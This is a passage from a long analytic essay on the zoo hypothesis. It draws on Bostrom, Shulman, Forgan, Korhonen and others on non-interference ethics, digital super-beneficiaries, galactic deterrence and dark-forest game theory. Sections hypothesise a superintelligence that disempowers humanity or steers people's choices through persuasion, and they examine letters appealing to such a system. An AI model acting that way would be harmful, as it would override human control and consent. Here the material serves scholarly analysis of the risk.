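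The observers might also be waiting for us to grow up, a variant listed in Brin's *Xenology*. Parents make similar judgments when they let a child fall off a bicycle but not ride into traffic. But many people die before their civilization matures. Bostrom estimates that about 5 percent of all the humans who have ever existed are alive now, so ending the quarantine tomorrow would be too late for the other 95 percent. The observers might also wait forever. Nielsen imagines a second alien visit about fifty years after the missile crisis. The visitor finds much better computers and two working probes in interstellar space, but a civilization that still cannot coordinate action on a planetary scale.

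The risk of dependence and the need for consent are still good reasons for helpers not to solve every problem or settle disputed questions. But neither these reasons nor the prospect that those left alone will mature can justify letting a plague continue when helpers could stop it easily and secretly, and nearly everyone would want them to.

A stronger defence of the observers comes from the ethics of intervening in nature. If they had a duty to prevent suffering on Earth, it began hundreds of millions of years ago, when animals were already eating and infesting one another. Observers who took this duty seriously would have rebuilt the biosphere long before it could produce us. Jeff McMahan argued in *The Meat Eaters* (2010) that humans would have reason to end predation if they could do it without causing more harm than they prevented. Singer has been more cautious, arguing that large-scale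 attempts to manage ecosystems would probably do more harm than good. His objection applies less to a civilization that has studied thousands of ecosystems than to humans, who understand them poorly.

Sue Donaldson and Will Kymlicka propose a middle position in *Zoopolis* (2011). They treat wild animals as members of sovereign communities whose territory and way of life humans should respect. Outsiders may still help if this does not undermine the community's ability to run its own life. Saving a community from a catastrophe can meet this condition, but ending all predation does not, because it would put the community under permanent management. This is the most defensible form of non-interference to apply to humans. Observers who followed it would leave our politics and beliefs alone but would still act against a disease like smallpox.

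Smallpox is evidence against keepers who are present, capable and kind, because we would expect such keepers to have helped. Defenders of the nursery version can reply that the keepers value our independence more than our lives, but such keepers are much less like parents than Brin's comparison suggests. The objection does not apply to keepers who are merely curious or indifferent.

### When people can ask for help

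If a child in a human reserve had leukaemia, the mother would know that minds just beyond the border could cure it, and she would ask them to. A digital civilization that followed a policy of non-interference would have to refuse. Governments that avoid contact with isolated peoples can at least argue that those peoples have shown they want to be left alone, but that argument would not apply to a mother who had asked for help.

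Respect for self-determination is a reason for aliens to keep quiet, but it is a reason for the keepers of a human reserve to answer when people ask for help. Those people can say what they want and refuse what they don't, so the keepers no longer have to guess. The keepers might still worry that human doctors would lose their skills, but adults can weigh that risk for themselves, as most people already do when they rely on medicine they could not make.

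Groups and individuals may want different things. Suppose the reserve's inhabitants vote to refuse all digital medicine to preserve their way of life, and the mother of the sick child is on the losing side. The keepers must either respect the vote and let the child die or respect the mother's decision and overrule the community. Letting people leave would solve part of the problem, but it would help less if the child's parents had voted with the majority.

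Bostrom and Shulman (2023), in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*, favour something more generous than a sealed reserve. They tentatively suggest that everybody should have access to at least "a fantastically good life", including the option of becoming something other than human. They think advanced AI could provide perfect health and extreme longevity. But they warn that powerful AI systems might easily persuade humans, and they propose special interfaces or guardian AIs to limit people's exposure. The same concern applies to Bostrom's serum, because a superintelligence that answered a patient's question about treatment might be able to choose words that made the patient's decision certain. Keepers who respected self-determination would therefore have to be very careful with advice, even if they could hand out medicine freely.

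Observers who leave a distant planet alone give up nothing they already use. But a digital civilization that covered the Earth with computers and left humans without farmland would be taking what humans live on, and most moral traditions condemn that more strongly than a failure to help, such as withholding medicine. This gives people a claim to the land simply because they were here first.

Humans would also have a claim as makers, though it may be weaker than it sounds. Jane English argued in *What Do Grown Children Owe Their Parents?* (1979) that children's duties to their parents come from friendship and affection, and end if the friendship ends. She denied that children owe a debt for sacrifices they never asked for. Digital minds would not have asked to be created either, and companies will have built many of them to make money. On English's view, our claim would depend on how we had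 treated them. Bostrom and Shulman think we may be the ones in debt. They suggest that successfully aligned AI systems, meaning those that act as their makers intended, may deserve compensation for the benefits they bring, and misaligned ones for the restrictions people place on them for safety.

### Minds that gain more from the same resources

A moral digital civilization would also have to consider its own members, who might make better use of the reserve than humans. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, call a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being a "super-beneficiary". The idea comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an objection to utilitarianism. The monster gains so much more from each sacrifice than others lose that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. Shulman and Bostrom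 argue that digital minds could be super-beneficiaries and describe nine ways this could happen.

Probably the simplest way digital minds could benefit more than humans from the same resources is by needing less energy to live. In an illustration from Shulman and Bostrom, if the energy that supports one human for a month could support ten digital minds for a year, it would provide 120 times as much life. Digital minds could also be happier. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that evolution made our pains stronger than our pleasures because an animal can lose its whole reproductive future in a few moments in a fire, while no single meal or mating matters nearly as much. Designers could leave out that imbalance. They could also create minds with wishes that are very easy to satisfy, such as the wish that at least fourteen stars exist.

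Some of these routes depend on disputed theories of well-being, and all require digital minds whose welfare matters morally. But Shulman and Bostrom need only one route to work. If one does, they say, a simple utilitarian who could count on everyone to comply would give all resources to the super-beneficiaries and let humanity perish once it was no longer useful. Milder principles also put humans at a disadvantage. If a government paid every person and every digital mind the same basic income, the rapid growth of the digital population could push the payment below what a human needs to survive. If it tried to benefit everyone equally per unit of money spent, most of the money would go to digital minds, since a sum that buys a human one more day might buy a digital mind another year.

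*Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objects that Shulman and Bostrom confuse how many digital minds there are with how well each one uses resources. They define a super-beneficiary as an individual, but one of their nine routes is that digital minds can multiply quickly, which does not make any one of them better at using resources. The distinction matters to anyone who thinks we should compare people's claims one at a time. A human about to lose her farm and starve has as strong a claim as any single digital mind, however many there are. The objection does not protect humans completely, because most people think numbers count when individual claims are equally strong, and would save five lives rather than one.

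Humans get more protection from the idea that we have duties only to those who exist. The philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that morality is about "making people happy, not making happy people". Shulman and Bostrom discuss this idea mainly as a reason not to create super-beneficiaries, and say that the complications it raises disappear once super-beneficiaries exist. But a digital civilization would keep having to decide whether to create more minds. Much of the case for taking over a human reserve would rest on minds that did not exist yet, and on Narveson's view those minds would lose nothing if nobody created them.

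Shulman and Bostrom point out a gap in this protection. Digital minds that already exist would also benefit from the humans' share, because a digital mind with more hardware can run faster and fit more experience into each year. Narveson's principle is also hard to accept in its strict form, since it implies that we have no reason to limit climate change for the sake of future generations. Most people who find the principle appealing would give some weight to new people and more to existing ones, and the reserve's safety would depend on those weights.

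### Reasons to share

Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies and do not conclude that humans should disappear. The first policy gives everything to humans, the second gives everything to super-beneficiaries, and the third gives humans 0.01 percent and super-beneficiaries the rest. A utilitarian who adds up everyone's welfare would consider the third policy about 99.99 percent as good as the second. Ordinary humans might consider it at least 90 percent as good as the first, because digital minds would create so much wealth that even a tiny share would exceed everything humans have now.

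Bostrom and Shulman add some possible minimum shares. One is that each person should have at least a quadrillionth of all the resources in the accessible universe, if no aliens have a claim to them. For 8 billion people, that comes to 0.0008 percent, less than a tenth of the share in the compromise. They also propose, with less confidence, that present-day humanity should control a substantial fraction, such as 10 percent. They note that utilitarians who want the largest total welfare don't care where or when it occurs, so they could take most of their share in faraway galaxies. Humans do care about location, which matters for a human reserve. If the digital minds wanted only the largest possible total, they could leave the Earth to humans, the only party attached to it.

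Bostrom and Shulman give four reasons for preferring a compromise: the risk of moral error, the variety of moral views, game theory, and the realities of power. The last two are strongest before either side has won. If neither side knows who will win, both gain by agreeing that the winner will share. Once a digital civilization is in control, it can no longer gain from the agreement in this way, though it might have other reasons to be cautious or to keep its word.

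The first two reasons could still persuade a digital civilization that had won. It might think that all resources should probably go to super-beneficiaries but remain unsure. Whether that doubt would save us depends on how it handled uncertainty. Suppose it saw a 1 percent chance that a unit of resources does 1,000 times as much good in digital hands as in ours, and a 99 percent chance that it does no good there at all. Multiplying the good by its probability gives digital minds a score of 10 and humans a score of 1. A civilization that chose the higher score would give us nothing, despite being almost sure that this was wrong. If it instead gave each moral view a share of resources in proportion to its probability, humans would get 99 percent. Shulman and Bostrom recognize that both outcomes are possible, but find it more plausible that the best choice under this uncertainty is to set aside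 something for existing humans, even if using everything for super-beneficiaries would probably be better.

Shulman and Bostrom also point out that people already accept the cost of protecting minorities with expensive needs, such as the elderly, the disabled, white rhinos and the British Royal Family. A digital civilization that protected humans would therefore be following a familiar practice. But the two also expect digital minds to think thousands of times faster than we do. At a thousand times our speed, digital minds would experience 100,000 years in one human century, and their descendants would have to keep choosing to protect humans throughout.

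Shulman and Bostrom suggest that humans might create a large majority of happy digital minds who want to preserve the arrangement and who pass this wish on to later generations. This looks much like injecting the child with the serum. They acknowledge the difficulty and offer two replies. The first is that a human child has a nature that its parents can leave alone, but programmers must give a digital mind some set of preferences, so they may as well choose good ones. The second is that a child whose parents had fixed its wishes might still have other desires that conflicted with those wishes, whereas designers could perhaps avoid such conflict in a digital mind.

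The first reply is better, though it justifies giving a mind good values at the start more than it justifies preventing the mind from ever revising them. Bostrom and Shulman themselves say that consent is not a reliable safeguard when somebody has engineered it. Parents do nothing wrong by raising a child to be kind to its grandparents, but they should expect the child to think about the reasons for that kindness one day. A wish to protect humans that could survive such reflection would be more respectable and more useful to us.

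### Moral appeals to a future superintelligence

In *An Appeal to AI Superintelligence*, Miller, Häggström, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2023) argue for sparing humanity in a letter to a future superintelligence that might be about to destroy us. They assume that it neither loves nor hates us, so most of their arguments appeal to its own interests. Turchin's *Message to Any Future AI* takes the same approach, as does *Dear Paperclip Maximizer, Please Don't Turn Off the Simulation*, which states that "we appeal not to morality but to instrumental value."

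The letter's few moral arguments show how easily an appeal of this kind can go wrong. Miller and colleagues suggest that there may be a universal morality that science or mathematics could discover, and that it might value biological life and the prevention of unnecessary suffering. It might, but it might also turn out to be the utilitarianism that would give everything to super-beneficiaries. They also argue that a superintelligence with no feelings should give its preferences much less weight than ours, and should wait at least until humans have created a superintelligence that does have feelings. This argument is decent until a superintelligence with feelings exists, but then it starts to count against us.

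The letter mentions that humans created the machine but does not explain why the machine should be grateful. One reader complained that the letter makes no positive case for keeping humans around. Another worried that its arguments might persuade a superintelligence to keep people alive without giving it any reason to make their lives worth living.

A superintelligence with no concern for others would have no reason to act on a moral argument, and one that cared about others would probably have thought of the argument already. When a user called Jeremy asked on the Effective Altruism Forum whether people should collect reasons for an advanced AI to preserve humanity, one person replied that the AI would be much better than we are at finding them. Such appeals might have more effect on systems that are still learning from human writing, and Miller and colleagues invite readers to share their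 letter so that it ends up in training data. Another person who replied to Jeremy thought human readers were more important. He wanted better arguments against people who would welcome humanity's replacement by machines, because the traditional ones rely on human creativity, and he thought they were becoming less convincing as AI overtook the average person in art, music and science.

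## Restraint out of caution about other civilizations

Even a selfish civilization with no interest in humans might leave Earth alone because it feared the consequences of interfering. It might fear other civilizations that punish or shun aggressors. It might also fear younger civilizations such as humanity, in which case the older ones would keep their distance for their own safety and make one another do the same.

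### The Galactic Club as a treaty

An association that wanted to protect young planets would need a rule, a way to detect violations, a penalty, and members able and willing to impose it. Forgan (2016), in *The Galactic Club, or Galactic Cliques?*, argues that norms between civilizations that evolved separately would need policing, and that a single message or spacecraft could completely break a ban on contact with Earth. His simulations suggest that several rival cliques are more likely than one Galactic Club, but a clique could still protect the planets in its own region.

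The Club's members could prevent conquest of Earth more reliably than contact, although the zoo hypothesis requires them to prevent both. A civilization that occupied Earth would have to use energy here, and its neighbours could detect the waste heat for as long as it stayed. But a short radio message beamed at Earth would leave almost nothing for them to detect.

Suppose, as an invented example, that a civilization gains 1 unit of value by seizing a young planet and loses 100 if the Club penalizes it. If the Club detects the seizure with probability *p*, the expected penalty is 100*p*. Restraint is then the better choice whenever *p* is above 1 percent, so a Club that missed most seizures could still deter them.

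Distance weakens the deterrent. News of the seizure travels no faster than light, and the enforcers' ships are slower. Suppose the penalty arrives 10,000 years later and the civilization discounts the future at 0.1 percent a year, which is very patient by human standards (the British Treasury uses 3.5 percent for most public projects). The penalty then shrinks to 100 × 0.999^10,000, or about 0.005. The planet is worth roughly 200 times as much, so the civilization would seize it even if the Club were certain to find out. To deter it, the Club would have to threaten a loss of about 22,000, which may be more than the civilization has to lose.

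The Club's penalty would deter a more patient civilization. At a discount rate below about 0.046 percent a year, a certain penalty of 100 would still outweigh the value of the planet, even if it came 10,000 years later. A civilization may discount the future because it might not survive to see it, and a rate of 0.1 percent a year suits one that expects to last about 1,000 years. A civilization that expected to last a million years, and had no other reason to be impatient, would still count the delayed penalty as 99. Civilizations old enough to reach us may well think this way. But a short-lived government or a band of settlers might be the ones deciding whether to seize a planet, and they could leave the penalty to their descendants.

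Deterrence would also be stronger if the enforcers were nearby. At the original rate of 0.1 percent, a penalty that is certain to be imposed outweighs the value of the planet if it arrives within about 4,600 years. If the news travels at the speed of light and the ships at a tenth of that speed, the enforcers would have to be within about 420 light years to arrive in time.

The members must also still want to punish the offender when the time comes. By then the planet's original inhabitants may be long dead, and a war would consume a lot of resources. An aggressor that expected the members to do nothing would have no reason to hold back. This problem is smaller if the punisher has its own reason to act. Korhonen (2013), in *MAD with Aliens?*, argues that a civilization that attacks another without provocation shows it is dangerous to everybody, so witnesses may attack it to protect themselves.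 *Why Hobbes' State of Nature Is Best Modeled by an Assurance Game* describes the same risk for individuals without a government: whoever attacks first marks herself as especially dangerous and the person to eliminate first. A frightened neighbour also would not wait for the rest of the Club. If it were 50 light years away, its ships could arrive within 550 years, when a penalty of 100 would still count as 58.

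But this deterrent works only if the neighbour believes it could be next. *First Attack, Final Offensive* (Dam, 2026) summarizes a model by Che, Huang and Lim in which one attacker faces two potential victims and can attack them one at a time as long as the bystander thinks its own danger is low enough. A civilization that seized a planet of hunter-gatherers might show only that it takes undefended planets, and well-armed neighbours could reasonably feel safe. Fear of witnesses therefore protects civilizations that resemble the witnesses better than it protects those that a zoo would contain.

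Even frightened neighbours might each wait for another to act. *Game Theory Narratives of the Three-Body Trilogy* (Navarro and Pereau, 2026) analyses a similar problem, in which many civilizations want a newly discovered planet destroyed but each would rather another did it. Dam reports that as the number of civilizations grows, the chance that at least one acts approaches 1 − *c*/*v*, where *c* is what a civilization loses by acting and *v* is what it gains if the planet is destroyed. The same formula can be applied to punishment. If a member would lose a tenth as much by punishing an aggressor as it would gain from having the aggressor punished, there is about a 90 percent chance that somebody in a large Club will do it. If a member would lose more than it would gain, nobody will.

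### The odds of getting away with it

Korhonen also tried to put a number on the attacker's risk. To escape punishment, he reasons, an attacker has to identify every important target, hit them all, destroy the victim's ability to strike back for good, and have no witnesses able and willing to attack it. The chance of punishment is then

P(punished) = 1 − P(identified) × P(hit) × P(destroyed) × P(no such witnesses).

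An attacker that was 95 percent sure of each factor would still face a risk of 18.5 percent. At 90 percent, the risk would be 34 percent. Korhonen compares this with nuclear deterrence on Earth, where some analysts think that the ability to destroy ten cities is enough to deter the United States or Russia. The ten largest American cities hold about 8 percent of the country's population. He concludes that an expected loss of 1 to 10 percent of everything a civilization has might deter it.

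The formula exaggerates the risk because it assumes that every failure leads to punishment. An attacker that missed one target might leave survivors who could not find out where the attack came from, or who preferred to hide. The formula also applies mainly to wars between civilizations that can hurt each other. Humans 5,000 years ago could not have struck back at anybody in space, so only the last factor, the chance of having no witnesses, would have mattered. An attacker 95 percent sure of having no witnesses would have faced a risk of 5 percent. That risk would deter the civilization in the invented example if punishment came quickly, but not if it took 10,000 years.

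Korhonen gives another reason to think helpless species are safe. If a species can never become a threat, destroying it adds nothing to the attacker's security, and a starfaring civilization can get raw materials more easily elsewhere. Like the indifference Ball described, this lack of motive would protect humans only until somebody found a use for the Earth.

An aggressor might also suspect a trap. Korhonen suggests that an advanced civilization could secretly follow young civilizations, or build decoys that imitate them, to lure hostile neighbours into the open and destroy them. He compares the aggressor to a sixteenth-century raider who sees the sails of pleasure boats off a modern resort and concludes that his war galleon has nothing to fear. If enough civilizations worried about making such a mistake, Earth could be safe without a treaty or even anyone watching it.

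### Quarantine against a newcomer

Fear of the newcomer gives the Club a more selfish reason to forbid contact. A ship that can travel between stars in a reasonable time is also a weapon. By Korhonen's figures, one tonne moving at a tenth of the speed of light has the energy of 0.1 gigatons of TNT, about twice the yield of the largest nuclear weapon ever exploded. A species that had just learned to build such ships could devastate a planet through malice, recklessness or a navigation error. Lane argues in *Self-Preservation and Information* that an advanced civilization would want to preserve itself whatever its ultimate goals, and would therefore watch other inhabited planets and protect itself against them.

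A quarantine of this kind gives its members a reason to police one another. If one civilization taught humans to build fast starships, all its neighbours would share the danger. For the same reason, human governments that agree on little else have cooperated to stop nuclear weapons from spreading. Members could enforce the quarantine out of concern about what a careless member might give humans, even if they did not care about humans at all.

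Cautious civilizations might watch others before making contact. In *What if LLMs Have Different World Views* (2024), language models played alien civilizations. The isolationist ones stayed hidden and observed their neighbours, then offered to cooperate with those that seemed to pose little risk because they were peaceful, isolationist or technologically inferior. This is weak evidence about aliens, since language models learn from human writing, including a lot of science fiction.

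Quarantine explains the silence better than it explains our survival. Members who worried about what humans might become could have removed the danger more surely by killing us when we had only spears. They would need some further reason to let us live, such as curiosity, conscience or fear of witnesses. The quarantine would also be least reliable when we needed it most, because once a young species was close to building starships, the older civilizations would have to admit it, confine it or destroy it.

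### The dark forest

Liu Cixin's novel *The Dark Forest* (2008) starts with similar fears but reaches a much bleaker prediction. It assumes that every civilization puts its own survival first, and that civilizations keep expanding while the amount of matter in the universe stays the same. It gives two reasons why they cannot coexist peacefully. The first is a "chain of suspicion". Even if we mean no harm, our neighbours can't be sure of that, and we can't be sure what they think we think of them. The second is that a weak neighbour can still become a threat, because a "technological explosion" could let it suddenly overtake a stronger civilization, perhaps while the stronger one's fleet is still on its way.

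According to the dark forest hypothesis, civilizations stay silent to avoid attack and may destroy any other that reveals its presence. Greg Bear's novel *The Forge of God* (1987) expressed the idea before it had that name. In it, a character compares humans to foolish birds who sit in a tree chirping and wonder why no other birds answer, when the sky is full of hawks.

*Dark Forest Theory*, Changkun Ou's 2026 formal derivation, makes the disagreement with the Galactic Club explicit. Its first condition is that no institution in the universe can enforce agreements, punish those who break them or impose peace. A working Galactic Club would violate this condition. The second condition is that no civilization can reliably tell whether another is benign or hostile. Ou argues that each of his conditions is needed because part of the dark forest's conclusion can fail if any one is dropped.

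### Games of first contact

Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis (2018), in *A Game of Stars*, explain why the suspicion might be hard to remove. People learn an unknown language by seeing how its speakers use it in situations they can both observe. Civilizations that only exchange signals share no such situations, so one might not understand the other's promise of peace. Jebari and Olsson-Yaouzis argue that both sides could then fall into a Hobbesian trap, each attacking because it fears the other will.

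A small game shows how the trap works. Two of its payoffs come from a simulation in *Higher-Order Reasoning under Intent Uncertainty Reinforces the Hobbesian Trap* (Kuusela and Roy, 2024). A civilization loses 1 if another destroys it and, in some of the paper's experiments, loses 0.1 if it attacks, mainly because it dislikes killing. The rest of the game is invented for illustration. Each side decides whether to strike, a strike always succeeds, and if both decide to strike, chance determines who shoots first. The table gives your side's payoff.

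| | The other side holds back | The other side decides to strike |
|---|---|---|
| You hold back | 0 | −1 |
| You decide to strike | −0.1 | −0.55 |

The game has two stable outcomes, or equilibria, in which neither side can do better by changing its choice alone. If both hold back, switching to a strike would lower your payoff by 0.1. If both strike, switching to holding back would lower it from −0.55 to −1. Both sides do better when both hold back, but each has to trust the other to do so. If you thought the other side equally likely to do either, holding back would give you −0.5 on average and striking about −0.33. Game theorists therefore call striking "risk-dominant". In this game, striking is the better choice whenever you think the other side is more than about 18 percent likely to strike.

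Witnesses can reverse this, because a third party might destroy the winner of the exchange. If the chance of that is above about 23 percent, holding back becomes the better choice for a player who has no idea what the other will do. Korhonen's 18.5 percent is slightly below that threshold, while his 34 percent is above it. The payoffs are invented, so the exact figures are unimportant, but they show how a modest change in the risk of punishment can change the better choice from attacking to holding back.

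In Kuusela and Roy's more elaborate simulation, two civilizations grow in technology along an S-shaped curve, and as they advance they can see and attack over longer distances. At each step, a randomly chosen civilization attacks, hides or does nothing, and an attack destroys any weaker civilization within reach. When civilizations gained something by attacking, about half of all actions were attacks, usually by a strong civilization repeatedly striking a weak one. When attacking brought neither gain nor loss, about a quarter of actions were attacks, and when it brought a loss, attacks became rare.

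The most relevant experiments give the weaker civilization a chance of overtaking the stronger one. When attacking carried no penalty, the stronger side always struck first. When it carried a penalty of 0.1 and each side knew this about the other, a strong civilization that treated its rival as rational never attacked, because it saw that the rival would gain nothing by attacking later. Attacks returned when each side thought there was a 50 percent chance that the other could attack without penalty. The stronger side then struck first in up to about 23 percent of runs, and the weaker one hid in about 30 to 50 percent. The 23 percent figure has a margin of error of almost 25 points, so it is only weak evidence that well-meaning civilizations would attack out of doubt.

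Kuusela and Roy also made attacking easier than it would be in space. In their model, everyone knows where everyone else is, attacks arrive instantly, and no third civilization can punish the attacker. Jebari and Asker (2024), in *Saved by the Dark Forest*, argue that the existence of third parties means we would not need to strike first. If we found a civilization near us, we should conclude that civilizations are common and that many others exist nearby unseen. Since they have not destroyed one another or us, something probably stops them. The argument doesn't identify what that is, but it could be a Galactic Club, fear of witnesses, or the difficulty of interstellar war.

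Dam studied how much the possibility of unseen parties matters. Ten of the sixteen treatments he examined assume a known set of players, whereas a civilization in his model can never be sure that it has found all its neighbours. In one example, a civilization has found a neighbour that is certain to keep attacking. It survives a round in which it isn't attacked with probability 0.9, an enemy attack destroys it with probability 0.99, and its own strike destroys the enemy with probability 0.9. On average, it survives into 2.63 of three rounds if it strikes and 1.91 if it does nothing.

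Dam proves that striking is guaranteed to remain the better choice in expectation, whatever else the civilization believes, only if the civilization puts the chance that some unseen party will act at 44.5 percent or less. This limit falls to 3.9 percent if the civilization looks two hundred rounds beyond the first. If nothing is known about the unseen parties, the limit is below 50 percent for any course of action.

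Dam's result weakens the dark forest's claim that striking first is simply rational, but it does not show that restraint is rational. Unseen parties might punish an attacker or help it. In another of Dam's examples, a strike against a harmless neighbour prolongs the attacker's life by drawing a weak enemy's attack, which leads a stronger enemy to look for targets elsewhere. A civilization would need some idea of what unseen parties want before it could take them into account in deciding how to act, and so would a superintelligence that feared how they would judge its treatment of humans.

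### Observability, speed and commitment

Whether fear leads to a Galactic Club or a dark forest depends partly on what civilizations can see. If they can see who attacked whom, they can punish the attacker. If they can see where others live but not what those others intend, they know where to strike but not whether they are safe. A small, fast projectile could be very hard to trace. By Korhonen's rough calculation, a telescope as sensitive as Hubble might spot a fusion-powered starship bound for Earth only 12 to 24 hours before it hit with some 20 times the energy of the world's nuclear arsenal. Distant members of a Club would find it even harder to work out who sent it. A known aggressor makes the problem worse. In a model by Baliga, Bueno de Mesquita and Wolitzky, an attacker that becomes more aggressive attracts more of the blame, which makes it safer for others to attack.

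How fast an attack needs to be depends on how quickly the target develops. Korhonen estimates that if a million civilizations were spread evenly through the Galaxy, neighbours would be about 200 light years apart. An attacker's information would then be at least 400 years old when its weapons arrived. In that time, a species with telescopes could establish colonies throughout its planetary system, and the attacker would have to destroy them all. Korhonen adds that 5,000 survivors growing at 1 percent a year could restore a population of 7 billion in little more than 700 years. Recovery at that rate would take about 1,400 years, which is still very soon for an attacker that wanted lasting safety.

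Distance slows attacks, which makes a first strike less attractive but also delays punishment. Delayed punishment is why the Club failed in the invented example. Distance therefore favours hiding, or perhaps simply ignoring one another, over both attacking and policing.

The ability to commit may matter most. In Kuusela and Roy's experiments, the stronger civilization could safely wait if the weaker one could bind itself not to attack later. Political scientists find the same problem in human wars. Robert Powell argued in 2006 that a declining state may fight a rising one because the rising state cannot promise to be generous once it is stronger. An outside power can sometimes make up for the missing promise. In a model by Chassang and Padró i Miquel, the prospect of intervention can help keep peace between two groups that are tempted to strike first, even if the intervention comes late.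 But the groups have to believe that the outside power will intervene, and if a Club's ships need 10,000 years to arrive, members who have not yet been born would have to keep its promise.

It could do this with machines. An armed sentinel in every planetary system, with orders its makers could not change, would punish an aggressor within days, and its enforcement would not weaken over time. But each member would have to accept such a machine near its own planets and trust whoever wrote the orders.

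Hunters could use sentinels too. Korhonen points out that a hostile civilization a billion years old would have had time to place them around most stars, and that waiting for its victims to develop technology would be a serious mistake. Oxygen in the Earth's atmosphere has been a sign of life here for more than 2 billion years, and nobody has destroyed that life. This is good evidence against ancient hunters who strike at any sign of life, but not against civilizations that hide or hunters who are too far away. It is also consistent with sentinels that protect young planets, if their makers reached each planet before anyone who rejected the rule.

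## Whether every civilization would keep to the same rule

The zoo hypothesis looks weakest in its assumption of uniformity of motive. However good the reasons for restraint are, every civilization able to reach Earth would need to have accepted them for as long as Earth has had anything worth protecting, because a single visit from one that rejected the rule would end the zoo.

Hart made the objection in 1975 using imaginary aliens. The inhabitants of Vega III might have had no interest in visiting Earth in 600,000 BC, but their descendants a thousand years later might have felt differently, and so might later generations. Even if the Vegans never changed their minds, this would not explain why nobody came from Procyon IV, Sirius II or Altair IV. *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (Wright et al., 2014) uses the term "monocultural fallacy"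 for the mistake Hart identified, which is to take an explanation that could be true of one culture and apply it to every culture of every species throughout the history of the Galaxy. By this standard, it is not enough to explain their absence by saying that aliens lose interest in travel, destroy themselves, retreat into computer simulations or exclude immature species from their community.

The objection is older than Ball's paper. As Centauri Dreams notes, Stapledon anticipated it in *Star Maker*, writing that "different kinds of races were apt to have different policies for the galaxy".

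The more civilizations there are, the less likely it is that all of them keep the rule. If each has a 99 percent chance of keeping it and decides independently, the chance that all of them do is about 37 percent for 100 civilizations and 0.004 percent for 1,000. Crawford and Schulze-Makuch make the same point in a passage quoted in Centauri Dreams' *Galactic ‘Nature Preserves’ over Deep Time* (2024). They argue that civilizations presumably vary in how much they want to expand, so the more there have been, the more expansionist ones we should find, yet we see none.

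Brin pointed out in 1983 that Earth's neighbours also change, because stars circle the centre of the Galaxy at different rates. The civilizations closest to us today are not those that were closest a billion years ago, so a rule kept only in one region would not have protected Earth for long.

But not every violation would have left a trace. Nobody could have received a radio message that arrived in 1300, so dissenters who only wanted to talk have had little more than a century to reveal themselves to us. According to Centauri Dreams, the astronomer Amri Wandel suggests that aliens who care mainly about technological societies would have to hide for only a few thousand years, or perhaps a few hundred, which would make the rule easier to keep. A ban on settlement would still have had to last much longer because, as one reader of Centauri Dreams observed, Earth must have been off limits to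 settlers for its entire existence.

The arithmetic also assumes that civilizations decide independently. If 1,000 civilizations all follow one leader, and the leader has a 99 percent chance of keeping the rule, the chance that all of them keep it is also 99 percent. Defenders of the zoo hypothesis therefore need to explain what would connect the civilizations' decisions.

### A founder with the Galaxy to itself

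*Temporal dispersion of the emergence of intelligence* (Hair, 2011) proposes that all civilizations may follow the lead of the first successful one. The radio astronomer Ronald Bracewell had earlier suggested that one old civilization might pre-empt the Galaxy in this way. Hair tried to estimate how much time the first civilization would have had to do so.

Hair ran a Monte Carlo simulation, in which he repeatedly drew random dates for the rise of civilizations from a bell curve and measured the spread of the results. Most dates fall close together near the middle of the curve, but the earliest fall in its thin left tail, where they can be very far apart. The first civilization can therefore arise long before the second, even when later ones follow each other closely. In Hair's model, the first may have the Galaxy to itself for up to 300 million years.

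A lead of about 300 million years is some 3,000 times as long as light takes to cross the Galaxy. Even a ship that took 100 million years to cross could do so three times in that period. With such a lead, the first civilization could have been present when every other one arose and taught its customs to each of them.

The younger civilizations might not have kept those customs. Children often reject what their parents teach them, and Hair's founder would be raising species with different bodies and evolutionary histories. The zoo rule also makes this kind of upbringing difficult, because it forbids contact with young civilizations. Humans have had radio telescopes since the 1930s and have received no instructions. If we are in a zoo, we will learn its rule only after forming our own habits, and some humans have already sent messages to the stars.

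### Forgan's test

Hair's model includes the times at which civilizations arise but not the distances between them. If two civilizations arise at opposite ends of the Galaxy 10,000 years apart, the second will have radio telescopes long before a signal from the first could reach it. *Spatio-temporal Constraints on the Zoo Hypothesis, and the Breakdown of Total Hegemony* (Forgan, 2011) tests whether an unbroken "chain of culture" could still connect the first civilization to the last, with each one passing the rule to the next.

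He put the civilizations in order of arrival, which he defined as the moment when each can receive interstellar messages. For each civilization *i* and its successor, he calculated a hegemony parameter:

H = c²(t₂ − t₁)² − d²

Here t₁ and t₂ are the two arrival times, d is the distance between the civilizations and c is the speed of light. The first term is the square of the distance light travels between the two arrivals. If H is positive, a signal from the older civilization can arrive before the younger one is able to listen. If H is negative, the signal arrives too late, and the younger civilization starts out with its own ideas.

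Suppose two civilizations are 10 kiloparsecs (about 32,600 light years) apart, and the second arises a million years after the first. Light covers 307 kiloparsecs in a million years, so H is 307² − 10², or about 94,000 square kiloparsecs. A signal sent when the first civilization arises reaches the second's location more than 960,000 years before the second arises.

Forgan first applied the test to a toy model. He placed civilizations at random in a flat ring between 7 and 9 kiloparsecs from the centre of the Galaxy, a region that includes the Sun, and drew their arrival times from a bell curve, as Hair had done. He tried five versions, with between 100 and 10,000 civilizations and different spreads of arrival times, and ran each 10,000 times. The first civilization was sometimes alone in the Galaxy for as long as 2 billion years. But further along the chain, H swung rapidly between positive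 and negative values and averaged roughly zero, so the chain broke repeatedly.

His second test used more realistic galaxies, in which stars had plausible ages, positions and chemical compositions, some stars had planets, and some planets developed life. Forgan simulated 30 galaxies under strict conditions for complex life (his "Rare Earth" model) and 30 under looser ones. In the sparse Rare Earth galaxies, successive civilizations arose up to about 300 million years apart, yet all 30 chains had at least one broken link. In the crowded galaxies produced by the looser conditions, the gaps were typically under a million years, and H was usually negative.

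Forgan concluded that one culture would rarely dominate a whole galaxy and that the zoo hypothesis is a "soft" solution to the Fermi paradox. He did not claim to have refuted it, and he accepted that one very long-lived civilization could repair any break in the chain.

### A mistake about the speed of light

One figure in this test is wrong, which affects how much the test can show. For the early history of the sparse galaxies, Forgan reports values of H of about 2,000 square kiloparsecs. He infers that one civilization could signal to the next for about 50 million years before the next could listen. The square root of 2,000 is about 45, and light covers 45 kiloparsecs in about 146,000 years, so the figure of 50 million years is more than 300 times too long.

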